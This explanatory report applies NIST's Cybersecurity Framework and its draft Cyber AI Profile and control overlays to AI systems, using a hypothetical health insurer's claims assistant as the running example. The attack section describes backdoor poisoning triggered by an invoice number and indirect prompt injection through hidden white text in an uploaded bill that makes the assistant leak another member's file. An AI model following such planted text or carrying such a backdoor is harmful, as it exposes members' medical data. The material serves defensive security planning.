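# A Security Framework for AI Systems Based on the NIST Cybersecurity Framework

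## The NIST Cybersecurity Framework and the parts of an AI system

The Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is a voluntary list of security outcomes, such as working backups or a complete hardware inventory, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Organisations use it to plan their defences and to compare them with those of suppliers and competitors. An AI system is software running on computers, so most of the list applies to it as it would to a payroll system. The list is harder to apply to the model, which a payroll system does not have, because the model learned its behaviour from data and takes in instructions and information as one stream of text.

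The CSF originated in Executive Order 13636, which President Barack Obama signed in February 2013. The order concerned critical infrastructure such as power grids, banks and hospitals, and gave NIST a year to lead industry in developing a framework. It required the guidance to be technology-neutral so that companies could meet it with products of their choice. NIST published version 1.0 in February 2014 and a modest revision in 2018. Version 2.0, published in February 2024, widened the audience from operators of critical infrastructure to organisations of any size or sector (NIST, 2024). It was still current in October 2026, when *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) used the framework's functions to structure NIST's draft advice on reporting technology risk to senior management.

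### Functions, outcomes, profiles and tiers

Version 2.0 of the framework has six functions, divided into 22 categories and 106 subcategories. Each subcategory is an outcome that an organisation can achieve.

| Function | What it covers | Categories | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern (GV) | Strategy, roles, policy, oversight, suppliers | 6 | 31 |
| Identify (ID) | Knowing which assets and risks exist, and what to improve | 3 | 21 |
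| Protect (PR) | Access, staff training, data, platforms, resilient infrastructure | 5 | 22 |
| Detect (DE) | Monitoring systems and analysing suspicious events | 2 | 11 |
| Respond (RS) | Managing, analysing, reporting and containing an incident | 4 | 13 |
| Recover (RC) | Restoring systems and keeping people informed meanwhile | 2 | 8 |

The Govern function is new in version 2.0 and has the most outcomes. Ten of them concern suppliers, which matters for any company that rents its AI model. A company performs all six functions at once rather than in stages, though ideally it rarely needs the last two, Respond and Recover.

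Few organisations need all 106 outcomes equally, so an organisation can select and rank them in a profile. A company typically writes one profile of its current security and another of its target, and the difference between the two becomes its work plan. Organisations with a shared problem can also write a joint profile, which NIST calls a Community Profile. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a draft Community Profile for AI.

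The four tiers, Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive, describe how rigorously an organisation as a whole manages cybersecurity risk. An organisation at the Partial tier deals with risks case by case, while one at the Adaptive tier keeps changing its practices in response to incidents and new threats. A company chooses the tier that suits its risks and budget, and NIST does not expect everyone to reach the highest. NIST also does not certify anyone against the CSF, so two companies can both truthfully claim to use it and have very different defences.

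NIST publishes two other frameworks with similar names. The AI Risk Management Framework covers the responsible use of AI in general, including fairness and accuracy. Megas and colleagues note that it refers to the CSF as one of the tools for cybersecurity. The Privacy Framework covers the harm that people may suffer from the handling of their data even when nobody breaks in, and data minimisation is one of its remedies. NIST (2026) finalised version 1.1 of the Privacy Framework in December 2026 for use alongside the CSF.

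### From one outcome to its controls

A hypothetical health insurer has 2 million member records and 400 claims staff, who use an AI assistant that runs on a vendor's model. When a clerk asks about a claim, the assistant fetches the relevant member files and drafts an answer. It can also send letters to members and propose payments for a person to approve.

One CSF outcome that plainly applies to this insurer is PR.AA-05, in the Protect category on identity management, authentication and access control. myctrl.tools, a site that cross-references security standards, reproduces its wording. To achieve the outcome, an organisation defines access permissions in a policy, then manages, enforces and reviews them. The permissions must follow the principles of least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task needs, and separation of duties, which means splitting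 a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone.

The outcome does not specify whether the insurer uses passwords or smart cards, or whether it grants access by job title or case by case. The accompanying examples are a little more specific. One is to review access periodically and whenever someone changes roles or leaves, and another is to consider the attributes of the requester and of the thing requested. These are suggestions, and an insurer could achieve the same outcome in other ways.

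For the means, an organisation can turn to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. A control is a specific safeguard. NIST wrote the catalogue with federal agencies in mind, but private companies use it too. It holds more than a thousand controls and enhancements of controls in 20 families, each with a two-letter code: AC for access control, for instance, or IR for incident response. Open Security Architecture's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, a public cross-reference table, links PR.AA-05 to several controls in the AC family. At the insurer they might work out as follows:

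- AC-1, policy and procedures: a written rule on who may open a member's file, and for what reason.
- AC-2, account management: a named manager for every account, and a routine for closing accounts when people leave.
- AC-3, access enforcement: software that refuses the request when a clerk who handles dental claims tries to open a psychiatric file.
- AC-5, separation of duties: a bar on approving a payment that one has proposed oneself.

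The catalogue also has a control for least privilege, AC-6. Even at this level, the insurer still has much to decide. AC-2 leaves blanks for the organisation to fill in with how often it will review accounts and how soon an account's manager must be told that a user has left. An insurer could write "every quarter" and "within a day", or "every year" and "within a month", and have the control either way, but under the second choice a former employee could keep reading medical records for weeks. Someone then still has to choose and configure a product.

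The links between outcomes and controls are many-to-many. In Open Security Architecture's table, AC-1 supports ten outcomes and AC-2 supports five, while AC-5 supports only PR.AA-05. A company therefore has to measure its progress by checking whether it has achieved each outcome, rather than by counting controls.

This openness lets the CSF apply to AI, since no outcome depends on a technology that AI has displaced. But it can also lead an organization to overlook its AI systems. PR.AA-05 covers permissions without specifying whose. The insurer could carefully meet it for all 400 staff and never consider the assistant, which also opens member files and can open far more of them in a minute than any clerk. Somebody has to work out what each outcome means for an AI system, starting with a list of the system's parts.

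### What there is to protect

| Part | In the insurer's assistant | Why an attacker would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text from which the vendor's model learned | Changing it changes the model; reading it may expose private information |
| Model weights | The numbers the model learned in training, stored by the vendor | Whoever copies them can run the model |
| Prompts | The insurer's standing instructions, plus each clerk's question | They reveal how the insurer handles claims, and often a member's details |
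| Retrieval store | Member files and policy documents, from which software adds passages to the model's input | It holds the 2 million records, and it is a place to plant text |
| Tools | The programs that send letters and propose payments | They act in the insurer's name |
| Logs | Stored prompts, answers and tool calls | They are a second copy of sensitive data, and the evidence of any attack |

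Security teams tend to overlook the logs. A clerk's question about a member's chemotherapy, the file the assistant fetched and the answer it drafted may end up in the insurer's debugging log, which may have looser access rules than the member's file. Deleting the logs would remove this risk, but then nobody could reconstruct what the assistant did during an incident.

The parts also belong to different companies. The vendor holds the training data and the weights, while the insurer holds the retrieval store and the tools. The insurer sends prompts to the vendor, which runs the model on them (inference), and both companies may log them. The insurer can apply AC-2 and AC-3 directly to its own store but not to the vendor's weights, for which it depends on its contract and on the supplier outcomes under Govern.

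### The main attacks

NIST maintains a common vocabulary for attacks on AI and has released a new edition in draft. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, Vassilev et al., 2026) sorts attacks by the kind of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft focuses on AI agents, which are systems that use tools to take actions, and has a separate index of attacks on them. The insurer's assistant is an agent in this sense because it sends letters. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) invited comments on the draft until December 18, so details may still change.

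The bulletin calls AI agents "Agentic SI Systems". US agencies have written "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for AI since an executive order of September 29, 2026. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term covers the same systems. This report uses "AI", which also avoids confusion with SP 800-53, where "SI" is the code for the "System and Information Integrity" control family.

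In the previous edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) grouped attacks on generative AI by what the attacker violates: the system's availability, the integrity of its output, privacy, the restrictions on its use, or the supply chain behind it. The same technique can appear in several groups because attackers use it for different aims. The taxonomy excludes failures without an adversary, such as the insurer's assistant writing the wrong sum in a letter because the model made a mistake.

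Poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from, or with the model itself. Availability poisoning makes the model worse overall. Targeted poisoning changes its output on a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning makes it misbehave only when the input contains a trigger. This form would probably be the hardest for the insurer to notice, because a model with a backdoor could pass every ordinary test and still recommend payment of any claim whose invoice number ends in a certain string. The insurer did not train the model and cannot see the training data, so it relies largely on the vendor for protection against poisoning.

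Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It requires no access to training. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system. In indirect injection, the text is in content that the system fetches, such as documents, tool results, support tickets and web pages (Salbego, 2026, *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*). Vassilev and colleagues list indirect injection under availability, integrity and privacy because the planted text can stall a system, corrupt its answers or make it leak data.

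An indirect injection at the insurer could begin when a claimant uploads a physiotherapy bill with a line of white text on a white background, instructing the assistant to copy another member's file into its next letter. When a clerk asks for a summary of the claim, the retrieval software adds the bill, including the hidden line, to the model's input. The model cannot reliably distinguish the insurer's instructions from the words on the bill, because both reach it as text in the same input. If it follows the hidden line, it opens the other member's file and sends the letter. An ordinary access check would find nothing wrong, because the assistant has permission to open the file and to use the tool that sends letters. This makes the CSF's access outcomes harder to apply to prompt injection than to the other attacks.

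Extraction of training data relies on memorisation, a model's retention of training data in a form that an attacker can recover. The attacker sends the model many queries and looks for answers that reproduce the original text. A related attack, membership inference, reveals only whether a particular record was in the training data, but even that can be damaging. If a hospital trained a model solely on the records of HIV patients, an attacker who learned that someone's record was among them would learn that person's diagnosis. The insurer's member files are in the retrieval store, not in the weights, so an attacker who wanted them would target retrieval first. If the insurer had the model trained further on its past claims, those claims would also be training data, and an attacker could try to extract them from the model.

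Theft of weights is the attack most like an ordinary break-in. An intruder or an employee copies the files and can then run the model without the vendor's restrictions and search it for memorised data, while the vendor has no log of the queries. The taxonomy also lists model extraction, in which the attacker reconstructs an approximation of the model from its answers to many queries, without access to the files. Strict permissions on the vendor's servers help against copying but do little against model extraction, because the queries can come from a paying customer with a valid account, so the vendor also has to limit and monitor queries. The insurer owns no weights and would not be the first to suffer from either attack, but an attacker with a private copy of the vendor's model could rehearse an injection on it as often as necessary and upload the bill only once the hidden line worked.

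## Choosing how to adapt the framework to AI

There are three main ways to adapt the CSF to AI. A profile keeps the framework's outcomes, explains what each means for an AI system, and sometimes ranks them. A control overlay takes safeguards from the SP 800-53 catalogue and adjusts them for one kind of system. A separate framework sets its own requirements, which someone then maps to the CSF. NIST is still writing a profile and a series of overlays. The UK government and several standards bodies have published separate frameworks.

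| Form | What it contains | Whom it serves | What upkeep involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSF profile | Existing outcomes, annotated or ranked for AI | Managers who set priorities and question suppliers | Revising the notes as AI changes |
| Control overlay | SP 800-53 controls, selected and adjusted for one use of AI | Engineers and auditors who already work with the catalogue | Revising each overlay when the catalogue or the known attacks change |
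| Separate framework | Its own requirements for AI | Developers and buyers who want one document on AI | Maintaining the requirements and their mappings to other standards |

At the insurer, the head of security could use a profile to show the board which outcomes the claims assistant puts at risk, and could use the same codes to organize questions for the vendor. The engineers would find the profile less useful because its outcomes don't specify which safeguards to install, so they would want an overlay.

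A profile probably takes the least work to maintain. An outcome such as PR.AA-05 is general enough to still apply when the technology changes, so only the notes go out of date, though there can be a lot of them. NIST's draft has more than 300 entries, covering 106 outcomes across three areas. An overlay is likely to go out of date faster. NIST builds its overlays by matching controls to the attacks in the 2025 edition of its taxonomy, and the next edition is already out in draft, so someone will have to check the match again. A separate framework would also create work for its users, since a bank that already reports its security under the CSF would need a second round of assessments for AI.

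NIST is staying with the CSF mainly because most of the work already exists. In a presentation on the profile, NIST argued for building on current practice and identifying only what is new, and observed that security specialists and AI specialists share little training and use different terms. According to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for public working sessions on the profile, stakeholders have consistently said that NIST should not create something new for AI. People who attend NIST's sessions on the CSF are likely to use it already, which weakens this evidence. Still, common codes have a practical advantage, and US agencies are starting to use them. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA dated October, cites CSF codes throughout its advice on AI agents.

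### The Cyber AI Profile

The December 2025 draft by Megas and colleagues has three focus areas. Secure is about protecting AI systems, including their data, their supply chains and the other systems they rely on. Defend is about using AI for cybersecurity, for instance to sort through alerts. Thwart is about withstanding attackers who use AI. The insurer's claims assistant belongs under Secure. The insurer would have to think about Thwart even if it had no AI, because criminals can use AI to write convincing emails to its staff.

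The draft has one table for each CSF function and one row for each outcome. A row begins with general considerations that apply to more than one focus area. Each focus area then has its own cell with a proposed priority, sample considerations and references, and the Defend cells can also contain opportunities for using AI. In the row for PR.AA-05, the general considerations advise organisations to treat AI systems separately from other entities on the network, with their own permissions, and to grant an AI agent only what its role requires. An insurer following this advice would review its AI assistant's permissions as well as those of its 400 staff.

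Priority 1, "High", marks the outcomes most critical to a focus area, which an organisation should typically address first. Priority 2, "Moderate", comes next. Priority 3, "Foundational", marks outcomes that matter in general but may be less urgent, and Megas and colleagues warn that it does not mean low priority. The entries under Secure for six outcomes on access and data are as follows.

| Outcome | Subject | Priority under Secure | AI-specific advice under Secure |
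|---|---|---|---|
| PR.AA-01 | Managing identities and credentials | 1 | AI systems may need their own accounts, so that people can trace their actions |
| PR.AA-03 | Authenticating users, services and hardware | 3 | None |
| PR.AA-05 | Setting and reviewing access permissions | 1 | AI systems may need new policies, because they can interact unpredictably |
| PR.DS-01 | Protecting stored data | 1 | None |
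| PR.DS-02 | Protecting data in transit | 3 | None |
| PR.DS-10 | Protecting data in use | 1 | It is hard to control what an AI system retrieves and shares |

Data in transit ranks 3 because AI barely changes the problem. When the insurer sends a prompt to its vendor, the connection needs the same encryption as one that carries a bank transfer. Authentication ranks 3 for a similar reason. The insurer has the new tasks of creating an account for the assistant and deciding what that account may open. Its systems can then check the account's credentials as they would any other program's.

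Data in use is data that a computer is processing at the moment, such as the member files in a model's input. AI greatly changes the problem of protecting it, because a model may reveal anything it can read. Megas and colleagues illustrate this with two retrieval services. One sends exact queries to a conventional database, and its owner can tightly control what comes back. The other uses AI to search by meaning, which makes the results harder to control. At the insurer, a database query for one claim number returns one claim, but a search by meaning for "knee surgery after a fall" may return passages about several members, including some the clerk has no work reason to read about. The draft therefore treats a model as being as sensitive as its training data and the data it can access during inference.

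Stored data is an exception to this pattern because it ranks 1 even though the draft offers no new advice under Secure. According to the general considerations, AI depends so heavily on data that tampering can ruin a model, though the remedies are still ordinary encryption and backups. The rank therefore reflects both how much depends on an outcome and how much AI changes the work of achieving it. An insurer could not tell from the ranks alone that it probably already has the means to protect stored data but may need to redesign its retrieval to protect data in use, which also ranks 1.

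### The case for dropping the priorities

Megas and colleagues call setting priorities "a subjective exercise", based on observations in the field, expert judgement or both. They publish no scoring method, so a reader who thinks authentication deserves a 2 has no calculation to dispute. Critics found the scheme unclear as well as subjective. NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the whole draft. Those on the priorities included requests for better definitions, an additional level, and an explanation of why the same outcome could rank differently in different focus areas.

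In April 2026 NIST proposed four options for its three priority levels. It could keep them but define them better, or add a fourth level for work that has to come before everything else. It could also replace the priorities with a scale (minimal, significant, substantial) of how much AI changes each outcome, or remove them altogether. NIST prefers the last option.

NIST has several reasons for removing the rankings. A hospital, a shop and a power company use AI differently and have different regulators, so one ranking is unlikely to suit them all. Some organizations will also be using a CSF profile for their own sector, and if the two profiles rank the same outcome differently, each organization has to resolve the conflict itself. Rankings could also become outdated quickly, and NIST's profiles for satellite networks and for positioning and timing services don't use them. If a security manager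 asks for money to achieve an outcome marked 3, someone may cite the profile as a reason to refuse.

Losing the priorities would mainly affect small organisations. One justification in NIST's presentation on the profile was that security teams are fully occupied and would benefit from prioritisation. NIST reports that participants at a January 2026 workshop stressed the needs of smaller organisations and of those overwhelmed by adopting AI. Without priorities, such an organisation has to work out for itself the order in which to address 106 rows of considerations. A clinic with one IT manager probably lacks the staff to do that, unlike a large bank.

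The scale of differences seems the better compromise because it would separate the two things that the present number combines. Stored data might be "minimal" and data in use "substantial", and a company could add its own judgement of what matters most. The scale would still rest on expert opinion, and applying it consistently would take care. For example, a mock-up in the April slides from NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) has the label "Substantial" above a Thwart entry stating that standard practices apply, although the labels may have been placeholders.

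### Undefined terms and empty entries

The draft does not define "AI". Megas and colleagues apply the profile to AI in the broadest sense so that the document stays useful as the field changes, and their examples include search engines, expert systems and scheduling software as well as language models. By that standard, the insurer's spam filter and the search box on its website may both count. Two insurers could disagree about what counts as AI and then compare profiles that cover different sets of systems. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the need for a consistent AI taxonomy among the main themes of the January meeting.

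This objection seems modest. If a company includes a spam filter unnecessarily, it loses a few hours on rows where AI changes nothing. A narrow definition could do more harm by leaving out a system that nobody in the company had thought of as AI. A list of the systems the company counted as AI would remove most of the ambiguity for readers of its profile.

The phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" is a more serious problem. It appears in many cells to show that an existing security programme is sufficient for that outcome. For example, NIST says that encrypting model weights is no different from encrypting any other stored data. But commenters pointed out that nobody has defined standard practice, that it may include legal requirements in a regulated industry, and that the phrase can hide places where AI does change the risk.

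The row for PR.AA-02, on verifying identities and tying them to credentials, supports the last complaint. Its general considerations warn that an AI agent may have access to data or tools that its user would not normally have, and recommend cryptographic signing to tie the agent to its credentials. The Secure cell in the same row has priority 3 and the stock phrase, so a reader who looked only at the Secure column would miss the warning.

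NIST prefers to change the phrase to "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." This wording is more honest because it reports what the drafters found without claiming what is standard. The accompanying definition would still describe the existing programme as sufficient for AI systems, within acceptable risk. Another proposed version reminds organisations to apply their safeguards to AI components, their integrations, and their output and action channels. That reminder would be useful to the insurer because its assistant's action channels send letters to members.

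### What else may change in the profile

The December 2025 draft was still the latest in autumn 2026. NIST's renamed project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, gives the status as "Reviewing Comments". The roadmap in the slides lists an initial public draft next, then a third workshop and possibly a second public draft before the final version. Anyone who uses the profile now is relying on a text that NIST expects to revise heavily.

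AI agents will probably get more space. Participants in the January workshop asked for more examples of them, and in May NIST presented three ways to respond: a separate section on agents, notes on agents under every outcome, or notes only where agents matter most. Other requests were about how companies divide the work, and NIST favours naming four roles in the entries: AI developers, deployers, governance and end users. This would help the insurer, which deploys another company's model and currently has to work out for itself which parts of each row are the vendor's job.

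NIST also favours an appendix on the AI supply chain and a minimum set of contents for an AI bill of materials, an inventory of an AI system's components. Commenters also asked for a machine-readable version that people can sort and filter. The draft's tables fill more than 70 printed pages, and a company that wants only the Secure column currently has to extract it by hand.

### The control overlays

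According to NIST, workshop participants wanted resources detailed enough to implement, but they also wanted the profile to stay general enough to remain usable as technology changed. Both requests are hard to meet in one document, but NIST can satisfy them by keeping the profile general and putting the detail in overlays. It launched the overlay project in August 2025 in response to feedback from the first workshop, according to its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*.

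An overlay can select controls from SP 800-53, change their wording, add guidance and set values that SP 800-53 leaves blank. For example, it could recommend in AC-2 how often to review the accounts of AI agents. NIST does not require organisations to use the overlays and describes them as a starting point.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project page, lists five use cases:

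- Adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant based on a large language model.
- Using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes from past data. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* mentions credit decisions and the screening of job applications.
- Using a single AI agent.
- Using several AI agents that work together.
- Security controls for AI developers.

The insurer would need the overlays for generative AI and for single agents because its assistant both drafts answers and sends letters. Its vendor would need the overlay for developers. NIST intends organisations to combine overlays in this way.

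NIST has published an outline only for the predictive overlay. In it, NIST (2026) works through the cases of a company that predicts when machines will need maintenance and one that screens job applicants' CVs. NIST starts from the attacks in its taxonomy, finds the controls that address them, notes which of these an organisation should already have, and tailors the selected controls to the use case. It can still add new AI guidance to a control that should already be in place. Each entry records the relevant stage of the system's life (training, deployment, maintenance or all of them) and the attack the control is meant to counter.

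For example, the sample entry for AC-6, least privilege, advises the organisation to identify the minimum access rights for "users, services, models, and pipelines". This keeps the catalogue's principle but applies it explicitly to models. The outline proposes but does not develop nearly 50 further controls, including encryption of stored data, filtering of outputs, differential privacy, and minimising personal information in testing and training.

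The outline assumes that the organisation already has a risk management process and the "moderate" baseline, which is NIST's standard set of controls for systems whose failure would do serious but not severe harm. A federal agency will usually know how its controls compare with this baseline, but a private insurer may never have checked, and would have to do so first or risk adding refinements to controls it lacks. NIST has invited alternatives to this assumption and plans to revisit it.

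The project is also late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the first two volumes, on methodology and predictive AI, to April–June 2026. In April the slides showed NIST still drafting both, and on October 20 the project page listed nothing newer than the January outline. The volume on generative AI comes next, followed by those for developers and for agents. NIST plans to complete the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

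Until the overlays appear, the insurer has to select its own controls. The draft profile lists SP 800-53 controls beside each outcome, but Megas and colleagues copied them unchanged from NIST's existing cross-reference table. For example, the dozen controls for PR.AA-05 include AC-18, which covers wireless access and has no particular bearing on an AI system.

### Frameworks written for AI

In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. Its 13 principles follow the stages of a system's life, from secure design to the end of its use, and each lists the parties it mainly concerns, such as developers, system operators and data custodians. Later that year ETSI, a European standards body, based its own baseline requirements, TS 104 223, on the code. The insurer could see fairly quickly which principles were its own responsibility and which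 were the vendor's. However, the principles are shorter and more general than SP 800-53 controls, and the insurer would have to map them to any CSF profile it already used.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation governs its AI. An outside auditor can certify an organisation against it, which is impossible with the CSF. The standard covers more than security, and a certificate does not prove that a given assistant can resist prompt injection. ISO/IEC 27090, a companion project, deals more directly with security threats to AI systems.

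The CSF and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divide the work by function, the UK code divides it by stage of the system's life, and catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems, divide it by what attackers do. Each arrangement exposes different gaps. If the insurer went through the functions, it might notice that it has no plan for restoring the assistant after an incident. A review of the stages might show that nobody checks the model again when the vendor replaces it with a new version. A list of attacks would bring up the hidden line in a physiotherapy bill, which the other two reviews could miss.

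There is a good case for using all three approaches, starting with the functions, because companies and governments already have frameworks and guides based on them. A detailed account of the stages in developing an advanced model, or a full database of attackers' methods, takes longer to build. NIST's overlay format partly combines the three approaches, since every entry links a control to a lifecycle stage and an attack.

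### Whether AI is ordinary software

NIST's overlay team says in its slides that the controls for AI systems "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software". It reasons that AI systems run on ordinary IT infrastructure and that many organisations already know how to implement and assess SP 800-53 controls. The sample table in NIST's January outline is consistent with this view. NIST adds explanatory guidance to all 11 controls in the table and recommends a value for a blank in one, vulnerability scanning, but does not change the requirement in any of them. However, the table is only a sample, and it covers predictive AI, which raises fewer difficulties than an agent that sends letters.

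The profile team's description of AI is harder to reconcile with this. Megas and colleagues write that the behaviour and vulnerabilities of AI systems tend to be more opaque and "harder to predict" than those of other computer systems, and that some weaknesses are inherent in the model or its training data. Programmers can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by correcting the faulty code, but there is no faulty line to correct when a model follows instructions in a document. Commenters on the draft similarly wrote that prompt attacks, theft of weights and risks from training data go beyond standard controls.

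Both descriptions can be true because a control can apply to an AI system but be less effective there than in other software. The outline's proposed controls include input validation (SI-10), which works well on a web form, where the software can reject a date of birth that contains letters. But a physiotherapy bill can contain almost any text, so a simple format check cannot distinguish a description of treatment from an instruction to the model. A proposed enhancement would restrict inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The insurer cannot restrict its sources because it has to read claims documents from people it has no particular reason to trust.

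Companies and researchers raised related concerns when NIST asked for information on the security of AI agents, which drew over 500 responses. Technology Policy Institute (2026) reviewed filings and found that the most frequent concrete requests included an agent-specific profile or overlay, identities and limited credentials for agents, and a "deterministic" layer of enforcement. This layer consists of fixed rules outside the model, which give the same result whatever the model has read. At the insurer, such a rule could stop any letter that contains data about someone other than the addressee. The layer would be ordinary software, so the call for it partly supports NIST. Conventional controls remain useful, but around the model, where they do not depend on its judgement.

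The definition of an incident may itself need to change. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the definitions in the federal information security law and in NIST's guide to incident response do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. For example, the assistant might put one member's diagnosis in a letter to another member, with no attacker involved. Every step would be within its permissions, so monitoring that looks for intruders would detect nothing unusual.

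## Writing a security profile for one AI system

The insurer can write a profile for its claims assistant without waiting for NIST to finish the Cyber AI Profile. NIST's *Quick-Start Guide for Creating and Using Organizational Profiles* (2024) divides the work into five steps: set the scope, gather information, record the current and target states, analyse the gaps and plan how to close them, and carry out the plan while keeping the profile up to date. These steps suit any system, but with an AI system, most of the unfamiliar work is finding out what the system consists of, what data it can reach and which parts belong to another company.

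### Setting the scope

A company can have several profiles with different scopes. Possible scopes in the quick-start guide include systems that use AI, human resources systems and factory machinery. The guide also includes questions about why the company is writing the profile, which parts of the organisation and which threats the profile covers, who will write and review it, and who will set expectations for reaching the targets.

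Suppose the insurer's board wants to know whether the assistant should still be allowed to send letters. The head of security writes the profile, the claims director reviews it, and the chief operating officer sets the expectations. The profile covers attacks on the assistant and information it discloses by accident. It leaves out criminals who use AI against the insurer, because Megas and colleagues allow an organisation to address one focus area at a time.

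The boundary should include everything an attacker could reach through the assistant. If the insurer included only the software it bought from the vendor, the profile would leave out the program that sends letters, even though the board asked about letters.

### Listing the assets

*Making Sense of Security for AI* presents a grid that Zeltser designed with Sounil Yu, who created a similar grid for general cybersecurity. The AI grid pairs eight classes of AI assets with the six CSF functions. The classes make a good checklist for an inventory.

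| Asset class | What the insurer would list | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| AI workload platforms | The database that indexes member files for search; the servers that run the model | Insurer; vendor |
| AI coding and orchestration tools | The coding assistant its developers use; the program that connects the model to its tools | Insurer |
| AI-generated code | Scripts that the coding assistant wrote for the claims system | Insurer |
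| AI traffic | Prompts on their way to the vendor; staff visits to chatbots that nobody approved | Insurer and vendor |
| AI model | The name and version of the vendor's model | Vendor |
| Training data | The text from which the model learned | Vendor |
| Runtime AI data | Clerks' questions, retrieved files, stored conversations | Insurer and vendor |
| AI agent identities | The assistant's account, keys and permissions | Insurer |

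The coding tools and their output are easy to overlook because clerks never see them, but a faulty script between the member files and the model could expose as many records as a successful attack. Zeltser includes only assets that need defences specific to AI, so the insurer has to add the letter program and the queue of proposed payments, which are ordinary systems the assistant can act on.

The first inventory will probably miss something. Megas and colleagues warn that suppliers increasingly build AI into existing systems, and that buyers may find it hard to recognise. For example, an update to the insurer's document scanner might add automatic summaries and send every scanned bill to a second AI company. Unless the feature is in the inventory, nobody will review its permissions or ask what that company does with the bills.

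Network traffic can reveal some of these tools. The December draft suggests sorting it into traffic from people inside the organisation, ordinary automated programs, internal AI tools, and outside sources. If one claims office sends large amounts of text to a public chatbot, the insurer can see that and ask why. It would not see a clerk using a chatbot on a personal phone, so it also needs to ask staff what they use, preferably without threatening punishment.

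### Classifying the assets

The insurer labels its data public, internal, confidential or restricted, and medical records are restricted. It can extend these labels to AI using the rule from Megas and colleagues that a model is as sensitive as its training data and the data it can access at inference. The insurer gives the model the stricter of those two labels.

The same model can therefore have different labels in different systems. If it answers questions on the insurer's website and can read only published brochures, it needs no special protection for the insurer's data. In the claims assistant, it can read medical records, so the insurer has to treat it as restricted. The vendor's logs of the assistant's prompts need the same label because they may contain passages from those records.

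The insurer could lower the assistant's label by cutting off its access to medical files. This would not work if the vendor had fine-tuned the model on past claims, because the model might have memorised some of them. A copy of that model on a developer's laptop would still be restricted, even with no connection to the insurer's systems.

The profile counts all the data a model can reach, including data it rarely uses. A typical question may require three member files, but if the assistant's account can open 2 million, an attacker who controls the assistant can try to open all of them. Narrower permissions would greatly reduce the number of records at risk, though the data would still be labeled "restricted".

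The rule covers only the secrecy of data. A model that reads only public price lists but proposes payments would get the lowest label, even though an attacker could use it to steal money. The insurer therefore needs a second rating for the harm that a system's actions could do. CSF outcome ID.AM-05 supports this, since it calls for ranking assets by importance to the organisation's mission as well as by classification. Megas and colleagues expect AI systems to need new classifications but do not propose any.

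### Dividing duties with the vendor

Each company has to protect the parts it holds, including its own logs, and the insurer is also responsible for what it allows the assistant to read and do. Both have to test each new version of the model, the vendor for general flaws and the insurer for mistakes in handling claims.

The December draft gives little direct advice on this division. Its entry on the roles of suppliers and customers recommends a bill of materials for AI components and otherwise refers to standard practice. The entries on due diligence and contracts are more useful. Megas and colleagues advise buyers to examine a supplier's data, training methods and evaluation methods before signing, and to check who will own the data and how the supplier may use it. The insurer could turn this advice into questions for the contract:

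- May the vendor train models on the insurer's prompts, and how long does it keep them?
- How much notice will it give before it changes or withdraws a version of the model?
- How soon will it report an incident, and which logs will it hand over?
- What will it delete when the contract ends, and how will it prove this?

A large vendor may refuse to negotiate with a single insurer or to describe its training data in detail. The insurer can then ask for an independent audit report, run its own tests on the model, or send it less data. If a serious risk remains, the profile should record the risk and the name of the person who accepted it.

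The contract also doesn't cover the whole supply chain. Megas and colleagues count all of a model's input as part of its supply chain, including what it reads at inference. By this standard, the insurer's suppliers include every clinic and claimant that uploads a bill. The vendor cannot vouch for those documents, so the insurer has to treat them as untrusted.

The draft's general advice for outcome GV.RR-02, on roles and responsibilities, is to make a human responsible for an AI system's actions. At the insurer, this could be the claims director. The vendor could hardly take on that role, because it has no control over which letters the insurer sends.

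### Recording the current and target states

The quick-start guide has a template with columns for current practices, their status and a rating, followed by the priority and goals for the target. In its worked example, a company has a written policy on system settings but enforces it unevenly, and rates itself 3 out of 5.

The insurer can describe its logs in the same way. It keeps each clerk's question and the assistant's answer for 90 days. It doesn't record which files the assistant retrieved or which version of the model answered, so an investigator could not explain how one member's diagnosis ended up in another member's letter. The insurer rates its current logging 2 out of 5. Its target is a log that lets an investigator reconstruct any letter, including the settings in force at the time. Megas and colleagues recommend logging those settings.

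The draft recommends keeping tested backups of validated model versions, clean training data and configuration files, so that an organisation can recover quickly from poisoning or a compromised model. The insurer can back up its standing instructions, settings and search index, but it has no copy of the model. It therefore needs a contractual right to return to an earlier model version for some months after a change. It also needs a way for the 400 claims staff to work without the assistant if no safe version is available.

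A company can start its target profile by copying a Community Profile such as NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile. The quick-start guide recommends adapting the copy by changing priorities and adding outcomes or guidance of its own. If the insurer didn't adapt the draft, its target profile would include backing up training data it has never seen and nothing about the letter program. The insurer also has to set its own priorities, because the guide calls prioritisation the defining feature of a profile and NIST may well remove the draft's priority ratings.

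### Finding the gaps

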